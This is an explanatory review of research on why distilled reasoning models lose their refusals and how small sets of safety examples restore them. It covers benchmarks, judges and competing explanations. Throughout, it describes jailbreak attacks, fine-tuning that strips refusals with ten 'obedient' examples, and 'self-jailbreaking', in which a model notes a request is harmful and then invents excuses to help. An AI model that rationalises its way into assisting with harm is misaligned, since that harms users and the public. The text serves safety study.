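# How Much Safety Data Keeps a Distilled Reasoning Model Safe, and What That Shows About Why Safety Is Lost

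## Reasoning distillation, lost refusals and how safety data is counted

Reasoning distillation trains a language model to work through problems step by step by imitating a stronger model. The stronger model, or teacher, answers a set of questions, writing out a long reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before each final answer. Developers then fine-tune a weaker model, the student, on these texts, which means they train it further to predict each next piece of the teacher's text. The method is cheap and can greatly raise scores in mathematics and science. But it also has an unintended side effect: students that refused harmful requests before the training often answer them afterwards, even when the training data contains only mathematics, science or code.

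Several research groups have tried to repair the damage with small, counted sets of safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a safe response. The number of examples a student needs matters to anyone who releases such models. It also bears on why the refusals disappear, since ten or fifty examples can more plausibly restore an ability than create one from nothing. But the numbers need careful interpretation, because studies differ in how they count safety data and in what they count as a safe answer.

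### The example of s1.1-7B

These experiments repeatedly use one student model, s1.1-7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba that had already gone through safety training.

The recipe comes from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, who wanted to know how little data could turn a chat model into a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics with some science, law and logic, and had Google's Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they sampled 1,000 across subject areas, favouring long traces. A week after releasing the first version, they kept the questions but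 replaced Gemini's solutions with new ones from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Models trained on this second set are called s1.1. An automatic grader marked only 63.0% of the DeepSeek solutions as correct, but they kept the wrong ones too because they cared more about conveying the process of reasoning than about right answers.

The training is short. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16 examples, for a total of 315 gradient steps, or parameter updates. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this took about seven hours of processor time and cost a few tens of dollars.

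Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 7B model before and after reasoning distillation. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 97.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 28.0% for s1.1-7B. On StrongREJECT, another such set, it fell from 94.6% to 38.0%. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 19.2% to 81.4%. The starting accuracy looks low, since Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, got 65.2% from the same Qwen model, so the true gain in mathematics is probably smaller. The starting safety scores don't have this discrepancy, because Wang and colleagues measured 95.5% on StrongREJECT and 95.0% on JailbreakBench for the original model, close to Xie's numbers.

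The other student models that come up often are DeepSeek's R1-Distill family. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, roughly 800 times as many as s1.1 used.

### STAR-1 and SafeChain

Most of the safety examples in these experiments come from two public datasets, which differ in more than size.

Wang and colleagues built STAR-1 through drastic filtering, as was done for s1. They pooled 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources, then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and items that closely resembled questions in the test sets, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. For each category, the group had written a policy stating what a model should do with such a request and under which rules. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request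 with the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. In these traces, the model works out which rule applies before it declines.

GPT-4o then scored every item from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace used only the relevant policy, and whether the reasoning was coherent. Wang and colleagues kept the 2,368 items that scored 10 on all three, then cut them to 1,000 by repeatedly discarding items from over-represented categories and sources. Every request in STAR-1 is harmful. In a separate experiment on over-refusal, they added up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but these are not part of the dataset.

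*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, some worded plainly and others deceptively. The 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model wrote five responses to each. The researchers kept an instruction only if an automatic safety classifier passed all five responses, then picked one at random. No policy guided the traces, and no one scored the quality of the reasoning. Of the 40,000 items that remained, 22,112 are harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers. Only 17,888, or 45%, are safety examples in the sense used here.

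That matters for Wang and colleagues' comparison of STAR-1 with 1,000 items drawn at random from SafeChain. The two sets are the same size, but the SafeChain sample should contain only about 447 harmful requests.

### What the tests and the judges measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. The safety rate is the share that get a safe response. The two add up to 100% if they are measured with the same judge and cut-off. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that only sounds dangerous.

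Four test sets supply most of the requests:

- StrongREJECT has 313 plainly worded harmful requests, on subjects such as disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, sexual content and violence.
- JailbreakBench contributes 100 kinds of misuse, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, but in spite of the benchmark's name, Wang and colleagues use these items to test refusal of disallowed content and leave jailbreaks to another set.
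- WildJailbreak does test jailbreaks. Language models wrote its prompts using tactics that people had tried on real chatbots. Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues each test on a random 250.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with borderline questions. A typical harmless one asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning a running computer program.

Researchers often report XSTest results as the share of questions the model did not refuse, so higher is better. Xie and colleagues give s1.1-7B a score of 100.0%, but this is less impressive than it seems because the model seldom refuses anything.

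Another model usually decides which responses are safe, because there are too many to read by hand, and the same student can get quite different results depending on the judge. Xie and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels a response safe or unsafe, and corrected its known false alarms by hand. They found that 62% of s1.1-7B's responses on StrongREJECT were unsafe. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as harmful. They report an ASR of 80.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. Their cut-off is strict, since a score of 2 covers answers that are mostly unhelpful but give one non-trivial detail, as well as answers with only vague general guidance. A classifier with only two labels may well label some of those answers safe.

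The judge probably doesn't explain all of that 18-point gap. Yong and Bach also fixed the model's thinking at 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and sampled its text with some randomness. Xie and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Jiang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tested several judges on the same responses. They collected 360 responses from six reasoning models, had people label them, and dropped 88 that the labellers could not decide on. On the remaining 272, a simple search for refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5%, a classifier from the HarmBench project 80.9% and Llama Guard 88.2%. Even Llama Guard disagreed with the human labels on about one response in eight, and this sample excluded the hardest cases.

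The measured safety rate also depends on which text is judged. Jiang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately for DeepSeek's models on StrongREJECT. The answer was safe in 63.5% of responses, but 22.4% of responses had a safe answer after an unsafe trace, so both were safe in only 41.1%. Yong and Bach judge only the answer.

Two papers can report different safety scores for the same model even when their set-ups are nominally identical. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested the R1-Distill models on StrongREJECT with Llama Guard and greedy decoding. Their results nearly match for the 7B model (36.4% and 36.1% safe) but differ widely for the 14B model (42.8% and 68.4%). Showing the judge the reasoning trace in only one of the papers could produce such a gap, but then the 7B figures should differ too. It is therefore safer to compare a treated model only with the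 untreated model from the same paper, and to be wary of ranking doses of safety data across papers by their final scores.

### Ways to count a dose

The simplest unit for counting safety data is the number of safety examples, but it leaves out how much other data is in the mixture. The second common unit accounts for this by giving safety examples as a share of the mixture, which is *n* / (*n* + *N*) for *n* safety examples and *N* reasoning examples.

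Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model with some of STAR-1 mixed into the 1,000 reasoning examples. They label each mixture by the percentage of STAR-1 used, which is easy to confuse with STAR-1's share of the mixture. The two percentages are close when little of STAR-1 is used. "5% of STAR-1" is 50 examples out of 1,050, or 4.8% of the mixture. The gap widens as more is added, so 50% of STAR-1 is 500 examples out of 1,500, or a third of the mixture. The last two columns of the table use the published s1 settings of five epochs and batches of 16, which Yong and Bach say they followed.

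| Label | Safety examples | Share of mixture | Average safety examples per batch | Total gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of STAR-1 | 50 | 4.8% | 0.8 | 330 |
| 10% of STAR-1 | 100 | 9.1% | 1.5 | 345 |
| 25% of STAR-1 | 250 | 20.0% | 3.2 | 395 |
| 50% of STAR-1 | 500 | 33.3% | 5.3 | 470 |

Safety data's share of the training total depends heavily on the student model. The 1,000 examples in STAR-1 would make up half of s1.1-7B's combined reasoning and safety training data, but only about 0.12% for an R1-Distill model, which has 800,000 reasoning distillation samples. However, Wang and colleagues train the R1-Distill models on STAR-1 in a separate, later stage, where every batch consists entirely of safety examples. Safety data can therefore be a tiny share of the total and still be the only data updating the parameters at the end of training.

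A third way to measure safety data is by tokens, which makes its share smaller still. Fine-tuning trains the student to predict each token of the response, so a long response contributes more terms to the training loss than a short one. The original s1 dataset, with Gemini's traces, has 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per question. STAR-1's traces can be far shorter; one example that Wang and colleagues print has fewer than 200 words, including the answer. If safety examples average 300 tokens, 50 of them add 15,000 tokens to the 4.7 million, so safety data makes up 4.8% of the examples but 0.3% of the tokens. The 300 is a guess, and the DeepSeek traces in s1.1 may differ in length from Gemini's, but any reasonable correction would still leave a gap between the two percentages.

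The number of gradient steps is how many times training changes the parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues take 315 steps to train for five epochs on 1,000 examples, while Wang and colleagues take 40 because they use larger batches, of 128. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and Xie and colleagues set it five times as high as either of those groups. Two studies can therefore both report "1,000 examples" and still change the student by very different amounts. Over five epochs, a student also sees each of its 50 safety examples five times.

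No single unit is enough to determine which dose of safety data is larger. The number of examples works best as the main figure because every study reports it, and the share can be listed beside it when the size of the reasoning data is known.

### Fraction recovered

Raw safety rates are hard to compare when students start from different depths. A model that climbs from 38% to 66% has gained 28 points, which is a lot or a little depending on how far it had fallen. The fraction recovered puts the gain on a common scale:

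F(*d*) = (S*d* − S0) / (Sref − S0)

Here S0 is the safety rate of the distilled student without safety data, S*d* is its rate after dose *d*, and Sref is the rate of a stated reference model, normally the student before distillation. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a return to the reference model's rate. With attack success rates, the same quantity is (A0 − A*d*) / (A0 − Aref). For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, Xie and colleagues' figures give a gap of 94.6 − 38.0 = 56.6 points, so a dose that brought the model to 66.3% would recover half of the gap.

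The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. On WildJailbreak, the original Qwen model was safe only 56.8% of the time, and distillation lowered that to 48.8%. With 250 prompts, a drop of 8 points is not much more than chance could produce. Because the gap is so small, each prompt that flips from unsafe to safe adds 5 percentage points to the fraction recovered, and a treatment that makes the student more resistant to jailbreaks than the original Qwen can score well above 1. Such a student has learned something new, so calling the gain recovery would be misleading. The measure works much better on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench because distillation opened wide gaps there, although JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way for a model near 28%.

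The reference model must be chosen with equal care. The obvious choice for s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. The choice is less obvious for most of the R1-Distill family. Wang and colleagues compare DeepSeek's 7B student with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Jiang and colleagues list the student's starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics. A fraction computed against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how close the student comes to a related safety-trained model, but not how safe its own starting model was.

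## What each explanation of the safety loss predicts

Recovery curves can help explain why distilled students stop refusing only if the proposed explanations predict different curves. Researchers have put forward five main explanations, some of which can be true together. Forgetting and suppression concern what remains in the student after distillation, missing coverage concerns the training data, and self-jailbreaking concerns how individual responses go wrong. The fifth is that safety and reasoning conflict, so a student can gain one only by losing some of the other.

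### Forgetting

On this account, training overwrote what the student had learned about refusing. This would be a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an old one because both depend on the same parameters. Yong and Bach cite several earlier studies that explain the loss of refusals in ordinary chat models this way.

In one version of this explanation, safety is lost because a small number of harmless-looking training examples change the parameters much as harmful examples would. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, after giving it extra safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 random everyday instructions raised its ASR from 0% to 83.0%. Fine-tuning on the 100 instructions whose effect on the parameters least resembled that of harmful data still raised it to 54.2%.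 Examples that resemble harmful data in their effect therefore make the loss worse, but it also happens without them.

Forgetting may also depend on the length of training. Guo and colleagues tested the standard Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Its score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 fine-tuning examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. The ASR was already 75.4% after 100 examples and was 71.2% after 5,000, so safety collapsed early while the exam score kept falling. Guo and colleagues conclude that forgetting sets in with longer training and that something else causes the early loss of refusals. If so, forgetting is a more likely explanation for the R1-Distill models than for s1.1-7B, whose reasoning training was far shorter.

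### Suppression

Suppression means that the student can still recognise harm and refuse, but these abilities no longer determine its answer. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) develop a general form of this idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They divide task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They call forgetting spurious when a model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

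To tell the two apart, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and the same procedure still recovered 96% at the end of the last stage. The retraining questions contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

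Zheng and colleagues also tested a version of this with safety. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" persona raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0% to 99.8%. They then fine-tuned the damaged model on ten refusals written by the original model, and the share dropped to 0.77%. They find it implausible that ten examples could erase safety training on more than 100,000 examples.

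*R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) similarly argues that distilled reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to "activate" it. Given 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, two R1-Distill models told them apart about as well as ordinary chat models did. But this does not show that the student has kept its refusal behaviour, because a model can learn what counts as harmful from ordinary text without ever learning to decline a request.

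Other papers place the failure at different points. Guo and colleagues think that the model still recognises harm but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning mainly makes a model more compliant overall. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that signs of a coming refusal persist through the reasoning trace, then drop sharply at its last few tokens. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also assumes that the student keeps a latent safety ability. Its repair method steers the student towards refusing and uses the resulting responses as safety examples.

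### Missing coverage

According to this explanation, the student was never shown how to end a long reasoning trace with a refusal. An ordinary chat model learns to refuse in its first few words. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work that found safety training to be superficial, affecting only the first tokens of a response. A reasoning model starts by restating the problem and may write hundreds of words before it answers. Its earlier safety training didn't cover refusing after that much reasoning, and the distillation data consists of worked solutions.

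The idea has a precedent in *Jailbroken* (2023), which noted that models learn many capabilities in pretraining that their narrower safety training does not cover. The traces have a related gap, according to In and colleagues. They usually move from understanding the problem to solving it, without asking whether the request is harmful. This account combines suppression with missing coverage, because the model still has the knowledge but the reasoning pattern it copied has no step that uses it.

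Safety examples can also have poor coverage. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies five risky patterns in distilled safety traces, including failing to recognise that the request is harmful. Removing every example with any of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data. A dataset may therefore contain fewer examples of sound reasoning from a harmful request to a refusal than its number of safety examples suggests.

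### Self-jailbreaking

In self-jailbreaking, a model identifies a request as harmful, then produces an excuse in its reasoning for answering it. For example, when asked for help with fraud, s1.1-7B may write that this is a crime, then that the user might be a security professional, and then help. In other traces, it writes that the request must be hypothetical or for a story.

Yong and Bach named this behaviour and found it in models from several developers. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of successful attacks involved such an excuse. In more than 85% of these cases, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace, so they think the behaviour differs from simple forgetting. They accept that other mechanisms must explain the remaining failures.

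When Yong and Bach regenerated the excuse sentences until they contained no excuse, the internal signs of growing compliance largely disappeared. This suggests that the excuses help cause the compliance, rather than just justifying a decision the model would have reached anyway. Where the student learned to make excuses is less clear. Yong and Bach did not find common phrases such as "maybe the user" in s1.1's training data, so the student can't have copied them directly. It may have picked up a more general habit of reconsidering its first reading of a problem, which is useful in mathematics.

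### A real conflict between safety and reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned distilled 32B models on safety examples and found that reasoning accuracy fell, usually as harmful answers became rarer. They called this loss the safety tax. The idea can explain why safety was lost in the first place only if the trade-off also works in the other direction, so that gains in reasoning reduce safety.

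Huang and colleagues have some evidence for that. Three models that started from the same Qwen chat model scored 49.5%, 55.6% and 58.6% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after different reasoning training. They gave harmful answers to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4% of harmful requests, respectively. But three models are very few, and they differed in the amount and source of their training data, so better reasoning may not be what made them less safe.

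People use the term "safety tax" for claims of different strength. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning accuracy from before safety training (R0) to after it (R1), so the tax is R0 − R1 if accuracy falls and zero otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim by defining it as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. Huang and colleagues more cautiously call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, and only for the order they tested, in which reasoning training comes before safety training.

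The claim can explain the original loss only in a strong version, in which safety and reasoning compete for the same parts of the network. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports evidence of this kind from groups of neurons in which safety decreased as mathematical performance increased. Xie and colleagues instead think the tax arises because other models wrote the safety examples, in a style that differs from the student's. If so, examples closer to the student's style should reduce the tax, and there may be no deep conflict between safety and reasoning.

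### Which explanations can hold together

Forgetting and suppression are conflicting explanations only if they refer to the same ability. A student might forget some of what it had learned about privacy and retain the rest without using it. Guo and colleagues suggest that forgetting could also follow suppression as training continues.

Missing coverage can cause suppression, because a student that recognises harm may still answer if every trace it trained on led to an answer. Self-jailbreaking is a visible form of suppression, in which the student writes that the request is harmful and then argues itself out of refusing. A student that has forgotten everything about harm can't do this. A conflict between safety and reasoning is compatible with all of these explanations, because it would explain why reasoning training damages safety but not what the damage consists of. The strong version of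 the conflict explanation rules out a student that fully regains its safety with no loss of reasoning.

### Predictions on six points

The table gives the prediction of each explanation on its own. An answer-only refusal is a safety example without a reasoning trace.

| Question | Forgetting | Suppression | Missing coverage | Self-jailbreaking | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does safety rise at small doses? | Slowly | Steeply, levelling off near the original rate | Steeply, if the examples have traces that end in refusal | Steeply, but only for failures that involve excuses | No clear prediction |
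| Does it transfer to kinds of harm not in the examples? | Weakly | Strongly, for whatever the original model refused | Strongly | Strongly, where the excuses are similar | No clear prediction |
| Does a once-safe student need less data than a never-safe one? | Hardly | Yes, much less | Somewhat less | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Do answer-only refusals work? | Yes | Yes | Poorly, unless the student stops writing traces | Poorly, unless the student stops writing traces | Yes, at a cost in reasoning |
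| Does reasoning accuracy fall as the dose grows? | Only if safety training comes after distillation | Little | Little | Little | Yes, in every design |
| Can safety return without safety data? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if something blocks the excuses | Only with some loss of reasoning |

Suppression predicts that the student's safety rate will rise steeply and then level off at about the original model's rate, because safety examples would only be releasing an ability the student already has. A rise far above that level, which is easiest to see on WildJailbreak, would be evidence that suppression is not the whole explanation.

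Forgetting predicts weak transfer between kinds of harm because a student that has lost its knowledge of several kinds would have to relearn each one. Under missing coverage, the student only has to learn the general skill of refusing at the end of a trace, which examples of any kind of harm can teach equally well. Missing coverage also predicts that a once-safe student would have only a modest advantage over one with no safety training. Its earlier training would help it judge which requests to refuse, but neither student would have learned to refuse at the end of a trace.

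Training on answer-only refusals tests the missing-coverage explanation most directly, but its success is easy to misread because the student may learn to skip its trace and refuse whenever a request looks harmful. That would restore safety without teaching the student to reason its way to a refusal, and it would also remove the trace in which the student could write an excuse for complying. Researchers therefore need to check whether the student still writes traces for harmful requests after this training. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal dataset comes close to answer-only training, since it pairs each refusal with a short, fixed trace.

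Forgetting can also lower reasoning accuracy, since later safety training may overwrite reasoning just as reasoning training may overwrite refusals. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself establish a conflict between safety and reasoning. Mixing the two kinds of data should largely prevent forgetting, because the student keeps training on both. If accuracy still falls when the data is mixed and the safety examples are in the student's own style, that is much stronger evidence of a real conflict.

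Testing whether safety can be recovered without safety data is the clearest way to distinguish forgetting from the other explanations. A fixed prompt, or a change to the network's activity while it runs, can't supply lost knowledge about many kinds of harm. It could restore a suppressed ability, add a missing check for harm or keep the student from complying because of a justification in its own reasoning. The result may still be ambiguous, because a prompt to check for harm can produce refusals that the model never learned in safety training.

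### Why a steep curve proves little

Ten or fifty examples may be enough to teach refusal, so a student that recovers after that many need not have kept the ability. Refusals are short and alike. The student has probably seen descriptions of crime and danger in pretraining, so it may only need to connect a familiar concept to a stock reply.

The experiment with invented people avoids this problem. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, and as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model that lacked the tested facts would score close to zero after retraining. So a high score shows that the model kept the facts. A high refusal score is weaker evidence, because a student that learned to refuse every request would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful requests, even if it could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the ten requests in Zheng and colleagues'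 recovery data asks how to evict a tenant legally, and the original model refused it. Ten examples of this kind could teach a model to refuse very broadly.

Their argument from implausibility is also open to doubt, because if ten examples of obedience can turn a model that always refuses into one that almost never does, ten examples of refusal might be enough to turn it back, whether or not any of the old safety training survives.

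Guo and colleagues' results raise a similar difficulty. Bringing the ASR back to 0% took 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. In the longer runs, the safety-trained Llama models scored only about 28% and 31% on MMLU, close to guessing. Refusal may have survived damage that destroyed most of the models' exam performance, or it may be so easy to learn that even a badly damaged model can pick it up from 50 examples. The low exam scores don't show which explanation is right, because they may partly reflect spurious forgetting.

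Two hypothetical students illustrate the problem. Student A went through safety training before distillation and still has a suppressed ability to refuse. Student B comes from a model with no safety training and has to learn to refuse from scratch. Both students' safety rates follow the formula S(*d*) = S0 + G(1 − e^(−*d*/*k*)), where S(*d*) is the safety rate after *d* safety examples, S0 is the starting rate, G is the total gain, and *k* is the number of examples needed for about 63% of that gain. For both students, *k* is 10.

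| Safety examples (invented data) | Student A, once safe | Student B, never safe | Share of total gain, both students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| 20 | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 50 | 95% | 89% | 99% |

A researcher who tested only student A would see a steep rise and might conclude that the safety examples had reactivated an existing ability to refuse. That conclusion is true in this invented example, but the curve doesn't support it, because student B's rise is just as steep. A steep rise is evidence of reactivation only to the extent that it is more likely in a student that kept the ability to refuse than in one that never had it.

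Estimating that difference requires a never-safe control, meaning a comparable student without safety training. If the control had a *k* of 200, it would need 200 examples to make the progress student A makes with 10, and retained knowledge would explain the gap well. If both had a *k* of 10, retention would remain possible, but the speed of recovery would no longer be evidence for it.

A flat curve can mislead in the same way. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and raised its average safety rate from 38.3% to 99.5%. They repeated this with a lower learning rate and QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The average stayed at 38.3%, and none of the scores on the three safety tests changed. The first result shows that 1,000 examples were enough, so the QLoRA run probably changed the model too little. Someone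 who saw only the QLoRA result might wrongly conclude that the student had forgotten how to refuse and needed more examples to learn it again.

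## Experiments that mix safety examples into the distillation data

Developers can mix safety examples into the distillation data so that the student learns to reason and to refuse harmful requests in the same training run. Yong and Bach did this for s1.1-7B with four different amounts of safety data. With the smallest amount, 50 examples, the student refused almost as reliably as an ordinary chat model. They tried nothing between 0 and 50, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer examples would be enough.

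### The s1.1 experiment

The four sets of safety examples were random subsets of STAR-1, with 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples. STAR-1 and s1.1 mark the start and end of a reasoning trace differently, so Yong and Bach changed STAR-1's markers to match those in s1.1. Without that step, the student could have learned one format for mathematics and another for harmful requests. They call the model trained with 50 safety examples SAFE-S1.1-7B.

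They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the s1 data, once without safety examples and once with 50. They tested both students on the plain StrongREJECT requests, the same requests under three published attacks, and the ready-made jailbreaks of WildJailbreak. The table gives the ASR.

| Test | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B with 50 examples | Llama student | Llama student with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
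| StrongREJECT, three attacks | 85.4–92.1% | 14.3–16.8% | 87.2–93.8% | 14.4–17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Yong and Bach report an ASR below 5% for the original chat models behind the reasoning models in their main comparison, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the reference ASR is between 0% and 5%, the fraction recovered for s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT is between 0.94 and 1.00. The Llama result is harder to convert. Yong and Bach list Llama-3-8B among their safety-aligned models, but they don't give its score or say that they started from the chat version.

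The paper shows the results for 100, 250 and 500 examples only in a chart, without values, and describes the ASR as low with 50 or more examples. The chart also covers SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. The paper reports that SAFE-S1.1-7B refuses over 95% of requests on "safety benchmarks", which would mean an ASR below 5% on SorryBench as well. It also reports that the student kept its accuracy in mathematics and science.

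With 313 requests, an ASR of 4.9% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way (1.96 × √(0.049 × 0.951 / 313) = 0.024). The fall of 75 points is far larger than this margin. But going from 50 examples to 500 could lower the ASR by at most 4.9 points, so the margin is large relative to any remaining difference between the doses.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

The attacks roughly triple SAFE-S1.1-7B's ASR, but it stays far below the untreated student's. One of the three attacks writes the beginning of the response for the model. It succeeded 14.6% of the time, about as often as the other two. This suggests that the 50 examples taught the student more than to open with a refusal, because otherwise this attack should have undone most of their benefit.

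The WildJailbreak result tests the suppression explanation more directly, since suppression predicts a return to about the original model's level and no further. Xie and colleagues found that the original Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 43.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, and SAFE-S1.1-7B's rate is less than half of that. The two groups used different judges, but that should make SAFE-S1.1-7B look less safe, since Yong and Bach's method gives the untreated s1.1-7B an ASR of 90.7%, while Xie and colleagues' method gives 51.2%. The comparison is still rough because the groups may have used different prompts and Yong and Bach don't report a WildJailbreak score for Qwen itself. If it holds, 50 examples made the student more resistant to jailbreaks than Qwen was, which releasing a suppressed ability can't explain.

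The extra resistance probably comes from the rule-based reasoning in STAR-1's traces. The traces Yong and Bach print suggest that the student picked up this pattern. The untreated model tends to open with phrases like "I need to figure out how to", as if the harmful task were its own. In its printed trace, SAFE-S1.1-7B opens with "the user is asking", as STAR-1's traces do, and then looks for a policy that applies. This fits the missing-coverage explanation well, although a few printed examples can't show how common the pattern is.

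### Excuses without harmful answers

Safety training did not stop the self-jailbreaking. Yong and Bach found it in the traces of about 37% of SAFE-S1.1-7B's safe responses, where the student produced reasons to help but then refused.

A rough calculation suggests that excuses led to harmful answers much less often after the safety training. Before it, about 251 of 313 StrongREJECT responses were unsafe. Self-jailbreaking accounted for at least 20% of unsafe responses in every model Yong and Bach tested, so at least 50 of the 251 contained an excuse. Even if all 62 safe responses contained one too, at least 45% of responses with an excuse were harmful. After the training, about 298 responses were safe and 15 were unsafe. If the 37% applies to StrongREJECT, about 110 of the safe responses contained an excuse. Even if all 15 unsafe responses did too, at most 12% of responses with an excuse were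 harmful.

Self-jailbreaking therefore can't fully explain why students comply. Yong and Bach had shown that excuses push the untreated student towards compliance. In the treated student, they argue, a general drop in compliance outweighs that push, and they also measured this drop in the network's internal activity. The result is consistent with both suppression and missing coverage. If the cause was suppression, the safety examples may have restored the influence of the student's judgement that a request is harmful. If it was missing coverage, they may have given the student a new way to end the trace.

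The original Qwen model lacked this protection. When Yong and Bach appended s1.1-7B's excuses to harmful requests, they could get harmful answers from Qwen and from chat models of other families. This isn't a direct comparison with SAFE-S1.1-7B, because the excuses were in the request rather than in the model's own trace. The result still makes it less likely that the 50 examples merely returned the student to its earlier state.

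The 37% may also include some harmless cases. In the one failed attempt that Yong and Bach print, the request concerns malicious software. The student's trace includes the option of giving a general or historical explanation instead of instructions, followed by a statement that refusing is better even if the user is only curious. A careful person might reason similarly before declining. GPT-5's labels for the traces agreed well with human labels on 250 request–trace pairs (93.9% precision, 93.0% recall), but Yong and Bach don't report a separate check on traces from the safety-trained model. Whatever the exact rate, a monitor that flagged every excuse would raise many false alarms on this student.

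### The missing part of the dose curve

Fifty safety examples cut ASR by 75.3 points from 80.2%, which is 94% of the largest possible fall. Fifty was the smallest number tested, and the effect had already leveled off by then, so the experiment does not show how it grows with fewer examples.

The exponential formula used for the two hypothetical students gives an idea of what is missing. If the ASR falls from 80.2% towards zero and reaches 4.9% at 50 examples, then *k*, the number of examples needed for about 63% of the gain, is 50 / ln(80.2 / 4.9), or about 18. If the curve instead levels off near 4.9%, *k* could be 5 or 2. These possibilities lead to very different predictions for a run with ten examples:

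| Assumed *k* | Level at which the ASR settles | Predicted ASR with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0% | 46% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5% |

A few runs with 2 to 20 examples would distinguish between these cases.

Yong and Bach also report no repeated training runs and no error bars for the different amounts of safety data. Each subset is a random draw from STAR-1, and a different 50 examples might work better or worse. The 4.9% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, since 15 would be 4.8% and 16 would be 5.1%, so it may be an average over several responses per request. Averaging would reduce the noise from sampling text, but it wouldn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

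Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same model's evaluation scores sometimes changed significantly between runs, even with identical seeds and greedy decoding. Settings such as batch size cause tiny numerical differences that can change a token, and in a long trace one changed token can lead to an entirely different answer. A difference of two or three points between the 50-example and 500-example students would therefore be hard to interpret, even with exact values for both.

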